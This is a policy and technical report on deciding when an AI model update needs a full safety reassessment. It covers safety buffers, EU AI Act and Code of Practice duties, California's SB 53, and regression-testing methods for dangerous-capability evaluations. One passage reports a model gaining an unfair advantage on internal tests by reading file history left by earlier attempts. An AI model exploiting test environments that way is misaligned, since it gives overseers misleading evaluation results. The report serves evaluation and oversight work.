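A model's version number has no fixed relation to its risk. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, even though it looks like a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra and followed it by less than eleven weeks.

GPT-6.2 Astra was above the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol was below it, but general benchmark scores did little to predict this difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 6.2 points on a test of long office projects. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 5.3 points over GPT-6.1 Sol on the same office test. The two new models also scored within half a point of each other on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0.

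Sol may be only just below the threshold, which would make its similar scores unsurprising. The two models may also differ in research skills that a programming test doesn't measure. In either case, a gate that relied on these general scores could easily have put both models in the same category.

The dangerous capability scores didn't all change in the same direction either. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on the High-level biology tests and made small gains on the Critical-level ones. A developer that reran only the biology tests would have had little reason to suspect that Astra had crossed a threshold in another area.

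When the weights stay the same, a model's name is just as unreliable a guide to whether an earlier assessment still applies. In late September, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that run continuously and use GPT-6 Astra, and documented them in an appendix to Astra's existing system card. The model was not new, but an agent that runs continuously can take actions that a chatbot responding only to questions cannot.

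A developer can also change the risk by changing who has access. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in its programme for advanced security work, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for its predecessor, so it needed its own assessment. For GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI needed to reassess only the users and safeguards.

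### Testing every release or keeping a buffer

There are two broad ways to avoid releasing a dangerous model by accident. A developer can test every model before release. Or it can test thoroughly at intervals and keep a *safety buffer*, so that a model which passes one round is unlikely to have a dangerous successor before the next. The buffer is large enough if:

last assessed score + largest plausible gain before the next assessment + measurement error < dangerous score

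Suppose that experts consider a score of 60% dangerous, that scores rise by at most 3 points a month, that the developer tests every four months, and that the measurement could be 5 points too low. An update can then rely on the last assessment only if the assessed model scored below 43%.

A developer that tests every release doesn't have to forecast how much each update will improve the model's capabilities, and it has a chance to discover a sudden improvement before the public does. The main objection is that tests run on a deadline tend to be poor. In 2024, OpenAI evaluated an early checkpoint of its o1 model, and the checkpoint did worse on some capability tests than o1-preview, a version already in public use. OpenAI had formally tested the new model but had probably underestimated its capabilities.

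Periodic testing gives evaluators time for human trials, expert red teaming and better elicitation. A safety buffer can also allow for techniques that users discover after release. But the buffer depends on a forecast of AI progress, which is uneven. OpenAI's best public model was below the High threshold for self-improvement on 9 July 2026 and at High on 17 November, 131 days later. On a six-month schedule, the next assessment after July would not yet have been due.

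Buffers also become harder to maintain as models improve. When a model is far from a threshold, a developer can accept a modest rise in scores because the model would still be well short of dangerous even if the measurement were far off. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this reasoning weakens near the threshold, where a small rise on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability. The developer must then test more often or adopt the stronger safeguards before the model has that ability, which may inconvenience legitimate users.

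The disagreement is therefore about whether forecasting the next few months of progress introduces more error than testing a model quickly. The answer can differ by category. Automated cyber tests lose little accuracy when testers rush them, but a biology trial with human volunteers can't be done in a few days.

A release gate combines a test suite with a buffer. The suite runs on every update and can detect some of the progress, so the buffer only has to cover what the suite might miss. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar method: developers fully evaluate a nearby checkpoint, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within limits. In 2025, it judged these techniques "not yet reliable" and advised conservative estimates.

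### Sorting the changes

The table applies the five premises to common kinds of change. Its entries apply only if the reference model is well below the next threshold in every category. If the model is not well below the threshold in a category, even a light update needs a full reassessment in that category. The law may also require a full reassessment for updates that don't need one according to the table.

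| Change | Premise most in doubt | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Light post-training for style or a harmless task, with the same tools and users | The developer knows how the update differs | Release gate, with the suite run on the final weights |
| Post-training on programming, science, tool use or long tasks | The suite would detect a dangerous gain | Release gate with new elicitation, and in-depth tests of related dangerous capabilities |
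| Distillation into a smaller model | The safeguards still work | Release gate, with every capability and safeguard test run on the new model |
| Substantial further pre-training | The developer knows how the update differs | Full reassessment |
| Specialised training in a dangerous field, as for GPT-6 Cyber | The suite's pass marks still make sense for a model meant to exceed them | Full reassessment |
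| Same weights with new tools or more autonomy, as for dots | The earlier assessment covered this use | Capability tests with the new tools, and a new threat analysis |
| Same weights with wider access, as for GPT-5.6 Cyber | The risk was acceptable for these users | New review of threats and safeguards; old capability scores can stand if elicitation hasn't improved |
| A series of small updates that together exceed a preset limit on gains or time | The reference model is still a good comparison | Full reassessment, which creates a new reference model |
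| No change to the model, but a new method of attack or a revised threshold | Nothing outside the model has changed the risk | Suspension of the gate in that category until a new assessment |

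## When European law requires a fresh evaluation

A developer that offers its models in the European Union must consider the law as well as technical grounds when deciding which updates can skip a full reassessment. The AI Act sets the binding duties. The European Commission, which enforces those duties for the largest models, has published guidelines on how it interprets them. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply and contains most of the rules that matter for updates.

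### The AI Act and planned changes

The Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on a *provider*, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, if the model poses *systemic risk*. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

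The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. According to the Act's preamble, providers should do this throughout the model's lifecycle, but the Act doesn't define how large a change must be to require a new evaluation.

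The EU AI Act has a rule on planned changes, in Article 43(4), that resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Before selling a *high-risk AI system*, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

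A developer can't use the Article 43(4) exemption for a frontier model. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter that has no conformity assessment, so no initial assessment could cover later changes. A company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-6 Sol, however, might be able to use the exemption for planned changes to the tool.

Even for high-risk systems, the exemption will matter little for some time, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties it applies to. As Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the schedule for general-purpose models.

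### When an update counts as a new model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the start of a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run. They treat anything the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model, whether the work happens before or after release.

The version number is therefore irrelevant. The Commission would treat GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, despite their different risk ratings, and as two models if OpenAI did a new pre-training run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

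A provider still has to assess an update that is treated as the same model. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a much more capable version seems to be such a decision, although the guidelines don't give examples.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether

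computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original

If the modifier of a model with systemic risk can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier that becomes the provider of such a model takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the compute threshold at present.

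The one-third test applies only to downstream companies, not to the original provider, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a customer would normally have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it before becoming a provider. The developer is already the provider, so its duties continue even if its own update uses only a thousandth of the original computing power.

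The broad definition also seems to give some updates to older models a later deadline. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the European Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 that August. If both came from the same pre-training run, the 2027 deadline would seem to cover Opus 4.1 too, although Anthropic released it after the duties had begun to apply.

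The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees should be ready to defend its position.

### Light tests and full assessments

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the general duty to keep assessing a model into a procedure. Providers don't have to sign the Code. Those that do can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow it. Other providers must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and may face more requests for information, including about changes to their models. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

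Measure 1.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter has signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's lifecycle, at trigger points they have chosen and justified in advance. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, more computing power for each answer, or a change in the model's *affordances* (what its tools and surroundings let it do). If the results are worrying, signatories must broaden or deepen the assessment.

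In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must do a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market and again in the circumstances listed in Measure 7.6.

The fixed test suite in a release gate suits the lighter level well but is much harder to fit into a full assessment, for which evaluators need state-of-the-art elicitation, relevant expertise and enough time. The Code also requires open-ended testing and, with some exceptions, independent external evaluators. It gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate minimum for most risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI has sometimes published successive system cards only two to four weeks apart. Evaluators can start before an update is finished and run tests in parallel,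 but a developer that did a full assessment for each update would have little time to spare.

A full assessment under the Code need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A provider might, for example, reuse its analysis of how criminals attack hospitals but test the new version's hacking ability again. It would still have to show that the old analysis remains appropriate, and passing results from the evaluation suite may be part of that evidence.

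### Which updates require a full assessment first

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a *Model Report* explaining why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

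- A condition that the provider itself named as one that would invalidate the justification has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, *propensities* (how it tends to behave) or affordances have changed materially, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
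- New developments show that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because evaluation methods have improved or the tests no longer reflect real-world behaviour.

If the provider discovers such a problem after release, it must update the report within a reasonable time. If a deliberate change to the model causes the problem, the provider must complete the updated report and the full assessment that supports it before making the change available on the market. The provider can therefore release an update on the basis of light tests alone only if it can justify concluding that nothing relevant has materially changed.

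The Code doesn't define "material", but a change in capability probably requires a full assessment only if it gives grounds for thinking that a safety justification has failed. The five items are listed as examples of such grounds, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of controlling systemic risk. Read literally, the Code could require a full assessment after any material change in capability, including a large improvement in the model's Icelandic, which would rarely undermine an argument about biological weapons. Better long-term planning might undermine several safety arguments, even if the developer intended it for office work. The list also includes propensities, so a behavioural regression can require a full assessment even when dangerous capability scores haven't changed.

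A developer could build much of a release gate into its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and these could include a score above a set limit or a new type of tool. Measure 7.3 requires a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. These requirements resemble two parts of an FDA plan, the description of modifications and the limits on them. The AI Office receives the report and can later challenge the developer's judgement, but it doesn't approve the planned changes in advance.

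A signatory normally gives the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Although the full report can arrive late, the company must still assess a deliberate, material change before release.

### The six-month update

A signatory must also send an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, based on a new full assessment. It can skip this update in any of three cases:

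1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
2. The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

Developers can object that scheduled updates to these reports are redundant. They must already update the report when something material happens, so a scheduled update seems to add paperwork only when nothing material has happened. It also takes time from specialists who would otherwise be examining a new model.

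The exceptions partly answer this objection, since an unchanged model doesn't need a scheduled report. A report prompted by a material change should also restart the six-month period. The schedule therefore mainly affects models that have changed in ways the developer considered immaterial, which is where an outside check is most useful. Like Anthropic's former six-month rule, it also limits the drift from a series of small updates.

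The objection is stronger for a developer that thoroughly assesses every update and keeps a running total of the changes, because the extra report might contain little new information. But the AI Office can't know which developers do this unless it sees their reasoning, and the Code lets developers refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them.

A weakness of the first exception is that no scheduled report is due even if users find better ways to bring out an unchanged model's capabilities. The provider has to notice this itself and act on the fifth ground in the list.

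### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code contains a legal version of the relative capability assessment. A provider can avoid some duties by comparing a model with a *safe reference model*, and it makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
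- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The option for older models is generous because a model released before the Code can serve as a reference without a full assessment under it. The option becomes less useful as models improve, since the new model may not score higher than the reference, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Few developers in late 2026 would want to release a flagship model no more capable than one from early 2025.

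Samwald and colleagues set three further conditions for the new model to count as similarly safe or safer:

- After identifying the risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On all relevant, state-of-the-art light benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
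- The provider knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons. Only the second condition concerns scores, so an update cannot qualify just by passing a fixed evaluation suite. The other two require someone to consider what has changed and how a person might misuse it.

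OpenAI inferred the self-improvement rating for its August release from general scores, which might not meet the second condition. The Code treats self-improvement as a possible source of *loss of control*, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. To use Appendix 2 for that risk, OpenAI would have needed scores on benchmarks relevant to it. Readers can't tell from the public system card whether OpenAI had such evidence, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and can contain more than a company publishes.

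A model that qualifies relieves the provider of these duties:

| Duty | Normal rule | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation during a full assessment | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the provider can't find any despite searching early | Not required for that risk |
| External access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
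| Six-month report | Required for the provider's most capable models, subject to the other exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

Even under Appendix 2, the provider must complete the full assessment before release if a deliberate change materially undermines the original justification. In practice the two tests overlap, because an update that meets all the conditions for every risk is unlikely to have materially undermined that justification. The provider must still explain in the Model Report how both the reference model and the new model qualify.

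The Code is less clear about long chains of comparisons. A provider may complete a full assessment of an update without external evaluators if the update is similar enough to its reference model. The wording seems to allow the provider to then use that update as the reference for the next one. If each version scored one point higher and the provider dismissed each gain as minor, the tenth version would be ten points above the last model that external evaluators tested. A developer could prevent this by also comparing each update with the original reference, as in the FDA's monitor example, but the Code doesn't require this.

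### When the reference model loses its status

A model can stop qualifying as a safe reference, for example if researchers discover that it is better at planning cyberattacks than its assessors thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference model that supports the comparison or carry out all the duties it had avoided.

Six months is a long time when developers release updates every few weeks. If a problem emerged in November, a dependent model could stay on sale until May without an external evaluation, and the provider might have released several more versions by then.

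However, other duties limit the danger. Grounds for updating the Model Report within a reasonable time include an incident involving a similar model and evidence that the old assessment was materially inaccurate. If the provider finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The provider has six months to replace the legal basis of the comparison, but this period doesn't permit it to keep selling a model it considers dangerous.

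### An update with the same scores and a new tool

Suppose a developer updates a fully assessed model, and the new version scores the same as the old one on every light benchmark for biology and cybersecurity. The developer has also given the new version its own cloud computer, where it can install software and work unsupervised for hours.

The Commission would treat the update as the same model because both versions come from one pre-training run, but the developer still needs to assess the new computer tool. If the developer chose changes in affordances as a trigger point, it needs to run at least a round of lighter-touch evaluations.

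The equal scores are informative only if the evaluators let the new version use its computer during the tests. A model may answer security questions equally well with and without a computer, yet be much better at carrying out an attack when it can run commands and correct its own mistakes. In a full assessment, the evaluators would have to give the model the same tools it will have in actual use.

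Next, the developer has to decide whether the change materially undermines its earlier justification. The Code names additional tools as a possible cause of material change, but the answer depends on what the tool does. Adding a currency converter would hardly matter, but giving the model a computer it can use alone for hours would probably undermine any argument that assumed a person would carry out each step of a cyberattack. In that case, the developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the tool.

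The developer might still be able to use Appendix 2 for some risks. For cyberattacks, the update meets the second condition because its scores are equal. But it probably fails the first, because the model could now carry out an attack that it could previously only describe, and the third, because the developer knows about a new affordance that could increase the risk. Independent evaluators would then have to test it for cyber risk. If the computer gave no meaningful help with laboratory work, the model could still count as similarly safe for biology, and the developer wouldn't need external evaluators for that risk. But the developer would lose the exemption from the six-month report, which requires the model to qualify for every risk.

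The result would be much the same if the developer added the computer without retraining the model, as OpenAI did when it built its dots agents on GPT-6 Astra. The Code covers changes in what a model can access as well as changes in its weights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

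The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A company that had skipped external evaluators under Appendix 2 would need to be able to defend that choice. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

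The Office has also begun to explain how it expects companies to apply the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* summarises the Office's 3 August report on a meeting with signatories. A model's risk assessment can draw on evidence of how people use the model, as well as on tests from before release. A release test that only compared scores would leave this evidence out.

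The Office also wants to limit *marginal-risk clauses*, which let a developer judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what is already available from others. Developers may rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This makes it harder to justify a more dangerous update by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers who manages risk inside a company. Under the Code, signatories should assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. In the arrangement presumed sufficient under the Code, the executive who monitors risk management can't also run research or product development. This suggests that, for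 a release gate, the person with a launch deadline shouldn't make the final decision on whether an update is material.

### California's rule on modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 and relies more on disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks. The law doesn't set a numerical limit for a substantial modification, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer could therefore write release-gate criteria into its framework, and it risks a civil penalty if it fails to follow them. Under the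 EU Code, a signatory that makes a material change must complete a full assessment whatever its own framework says, although the public may see much less of the result.

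## Building the suite from software testing practice

A release gate needs a suite that the developer can run the same way on every update. Software companies have used such suites for decades, and the developer can borrow much of their practice.

A team of programmers keeps one shared copy of a program's code. Each programmer edits a private copy and then *merges* the edits into the shared one. An edit can break something that seems unrelated. For example, an online shop's program might charge €12 to send a 3 kg parcel to Norway until a programmer adds a student discount and accidentally reduces that charge to zero.

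*Regression testing* catches such mistakes. The programmers store the Norway order with the right answer, €12, and a computer repeats the calculation after every later change. In *continuous integration*, programmers merge their work at least daily, and every merge triggers the stored tests automatically. A test that passes is "green" and one that fails is "red". Fowler (2024) writes in *Continuous Integration* that "99.9% green is still red", meaning that one failed test is enough to fail the whole set. When a test is red, the team usually undoes the merge. Some teams use a *gated commit*, which keeps a change out of the shared copy until all the tests have passed. A release gate similarly holds back a model update until it has passed its tests.

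### Locking the versions

A failed test can be blamed on the latest change only if nothing else has changed. Fowler therefore wants teams to be able to rebuild last year's program with last year's tools, and to specify exact versions of any outside code they use. In *Continuous Integration*, a chapter on Google's methods, Tannenbaum also recommends *hermetic* tests, which run in an environment that doesn't depend on outside services.

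For a release gate, the developer would lock the questions, scoring code, prompts, tools, time limits and practice servers. If a language model grades the answers, the developer must lock its version too. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) reports that OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023 without changing its name. If a grader changed like this, the model being tested could get a different score even if it had stayed the same.

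Each attempt should also start from a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history left by earlier attempts. Leftovers can also lower scores, for example by using up memory that the next attempt needs.

Google tests the *release candidate*, the exact package it intends to ship, even if the same code has just passed the same tests. It does this partly because assembling the package can introduce faults. OpenAI's August cyber tests would not meet this standard because it ran them on near-final checkpoints. For a model, the release candidate would include the standing instructions, tools and filters as well as the final weights, since many faults in live software come from configuration, according to Tannenbaum.

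Locking the prompts can mislead testers about whether an update has improved a model, a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. Ma and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on recognising toxic comments, using four prompts. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 77% to 67% with a plain instruction but rose from 73% to 77% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A tester who had locked the plain instruction would have concluded that the model had got worse. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the same mistake could hide a gain in capability. A gate therefore needs one run with the locked prompts, for a fair comparison, and another with prompts that testers have adapted to the update.

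### Choosing tests by what changed

Large software teams save time by running only the tests that a change could affect. The source code shows which parts of a program depend on which others, so teams can often use it to identify these tests. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) calls a selection method *safe* if it never skips a test that would have revealed a fault. For ordinary code, analyzing the dependencies can guarantee that a method is safe in this sense. No such analysis exists for retrained weights, so developers can only measure how often a method skips a test it should have run.

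Qin and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms controlled by several separately trained modules. Measuring how differently the modules behaved did not identify the one that mattered most for success. A better method tested each new module by itself and ran the whole task only when the first result was close. It gave the right verdict on 81% of 48 updates, which was at least as accurate as retesting everything, and needed half as much testing. But a 19% error rate would be far too high in a test for biological weapons capabilities, and a language model has no separate modules to test.

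There is also no reliable way to predict which of a language model's answers will change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small open models and looked for signs that a correct answer would become wrong. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, the size of the shift in the model's probabilities after the update was more often useful. No measure was best for every update. In the toxicity study, the model seemed completely certain on 64% of the answers that went from right to wrong. These studies also looked for lost abilities, whereas a release gate is meant to detect new ones.

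Another way to save time is to run part of a suite and estimate the rest from past results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tests this on a company's AI agent, but measures only how well the method estimates total scores and rankings. Whether these estimates would lead to the right release decisions is still unknown.

For a release gate, it is safer to use an update's description only to add tests, not to remove them. For example, an update trained on programming would get extra cyber tests, but the biology tests would still run.

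### Tests that give different results on repeated runs

The Google engineers Ziftci and Cavalcanti point out that regression testing normally relies on a test giving the same result every time if nothing has changed. Programmers call a test *flaky* if its results vary anyway. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google were flaky. At that rate, a project with 1,000 tests could expect about 15 false alarms each time it ran them. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing at Google involved a flaky test, and developers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

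Google's remedies for flaky tests included rerunning failed tests and marking some tests to report a failure only after failing three times in a row. This is reasonable when most failures are false alarms, but it would be dangerous in a release gate. There, a failed test means that the model succeeded at a harmful task, and even an occasional success is evidence of ability.

Suppose a model can carry out an attack on 10% of its attempts. If the alarm required three successes in a row, it would go off only once in a thousand tests (0.1³). OpenAI's cyber range instead requires only one success in 16 attempts. For a success rate *p* and *k* independent attempts:

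chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 16, the chance is 81%. Testers may still need to repeat a run if the server crashes, but they should decide in advance which faults make a run invalid and keep a record of every run they discard.

Google also stops using very flaky tests until someone repairs them. Micco warns that this can hide a real fault, and Google gives the same warning about inconsistent results caused by the product itself. Removing a test from a gate leaves a gap in the evidence, so the developer should repair the test, replace it or stop using the gate for that category.

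Fowler's rule that any red test blocks a change doesn't work for individual questions either. In the toxicity study, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong after an update, so almost every update would fail. But an overall average can hide a large change in one area. Ma and colleagues recommend judging groups of similar questions, which they call *slices*. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of one of their test sets but accounted for 90% of the answers that got worse. A cyber suite could likewise report separate scores for finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network.

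Later work has developed this approach. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using hosted models write down how a model may behave, test each area of risk separately, and block an update that fails in any of them. Its early trials found regressions that did not show in overall scores, but it leaves open how to set reliable pass marks for models whose answers vary. *AgentAssay* (2026) replaces pass-or-fail verdicts with statistical ones and reports cost savings of 78–100%. Some of its methods analyse recordings of earlier runs, which can't show how a model with new weights would behave.

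### Adding a test after every failure

When a slow test finds a fault that the quick tests missed, Fowler recommends adding a quick test that would have caught it, so that the suite improves with each mistake. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies this idea to language models, with a frozen suite that includes past failures and runs whenever the model, its prompts or its main documents change.

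An AI agent's failures can be hard to reproduce. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each point in an agent's run where the outcome could vary, such as a model's reply or a tool's result. It then replays some of the recording while running the rest with new code. In a trial on six recorded failures, the tests caught the faulty code every time and accepted the harmless changes. The trial simulated the model's replies, so it shows that the method can test the software around a model. A new model might take a different action, and the recording would have no response to it.

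A release gate would have failed if, for example, an expert found a dangerous ability that the suite had missed. The developer would then add a test for that ability to the next version of the suite and run that test on the reference model too.

### Where the software analogy fails

The Norway test works because somebody knows the right answer is €12. A dangerous ability has no such specification. Developers mostly define their thresholds in words, so they must rely on expert judgement to choose a pass mark.

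The cause of a failure is also harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. When a merge makes a software test fail, the programmer usually has only a few hours of edits to search. Google's *Release Engineering* describes a system that archives a list of all the changes in each release. A model developer can keep a similar list of training data and methods, but training blends their effects across the weights, so the developer can't simply delete one change from the finished model. The developer can return to the old weights and lose every improvement, or retrain without some of the data and see whether the ability disappears.

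The most serious difference from ordinary regression testing is that a faulty dangerous capability test makes the model look safe. The same difference separates a release gate from the FDA's monitor test. In ordinary regression testing, Anthropic expects a model to pass nearly every test, so a sudden fall in the pass rate prompts an investigation.

Such faults can change a score greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, the score rose to 95%. If this had been a dangerous capability evaluation that cleared models scoring below 50%, the faulty version would have cleared the model for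 release.

Testers should therefore investigate large unexplained falls in scores as well as rises. Reading the records of failed attempts also helps. METR (2024) advises testers to separate "spurious" failures, which they could easily fix, from real limits on what the model can do. A failure is spurious, for example, if an agent understands an attack but can't open a file because of a wrong folder name.

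### Positive controls

Laboratories handle a similar problem with *positive controls*. A technician who tests a patient's sample for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If the known sample tests negative, the equipment or chemicals are faulty, and a negative result for the patient can't be trusted. A release gate can use several such controls, each checking a different part of the test.

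The simplest control is a *reference solution*, a stored answer that should pass. Anthropic recommends one for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works. It also warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. That advice is for ordinary agent tests, but developers choose some dangerous capability tasks because they expect current models to fail them, so they need a control to tell a hard task from a broken one.

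A reference solution doesn't test the tools, time limits or network connections. To test those, the developer can use the update's setup to run a control model that has succeeded at the task before. If the control normally succeeds on 90% of attempts, it would fail three times in a row by chance only once in a thousand, so the setup is probably broken. This is easiest when the update is to a smaller model, because a stronger one already exists. For the most capable model, there may be no stronger one, so the developer could train a copy specifically for the task or ask a human expert to do it through the same interface.

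Such a copy would also show whether the suite can detect a dangerous gain. Fowler judges software tests in a similar way, by imagining that someone deliberately damages the program and asking whether some test would always fail.

The update itself should also attempt some easy tasks that need the same tools, such as the range scenarios that OpenAI retired. Even if a different model succeeds, the update may fail because it doesn't format its commands the way the software expects. The developer should rerun the reference model too, since a control that always scores 100% might not reveal a small fault, such as a slightly shorter time limit.

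Positive controls don't close the elicitation gap, and they create new risks. A correct solution to a biological weapons task could be dangerous, as could a model trained to solve it, so the developer must secure both or use harmless substitutes.

### A staged pipeline for a model update

Software teams run quick tests often and slow ones less often. Fowler suggests a first stage of about ten minutes and a second that may take a couple of hours. Google's rule is to run only fast, reliable tests before a merge and save larger ones for later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that developers can't run dangerous capability evaluations constantly, so these need a similar division. The paper also favors evaluations that record partial progress. If a model completes six of an attack's ten steps when its predecessor completed three, the developer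 can see the change before a model can complete the attack.

Before training begins, the developer would lock the suite, describe the planned change and choose the reference model. The pipeline could then work like this:

| Stage | What runs | If something fails | Who may override the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the test software | Reference solutions and recorded attempts, to check the graders and environments | The change stays out of the shared copy | Nobody; an engineer repairs or withdraws the change |
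| Each saved checkpoint | Short question sets and a few agent tasks with partial scores | The developer adds in-depth tests in that area | The head of training may continue training but can't approve a release |
| Final release candidate | Positive controls, then the full suite on the update, the reference model and the latest release | A failed control makes the result invalid; a failed acceptance criterion closes the gate | The head of evaluations may order a repeat only for a fault on the list agreed in advance |
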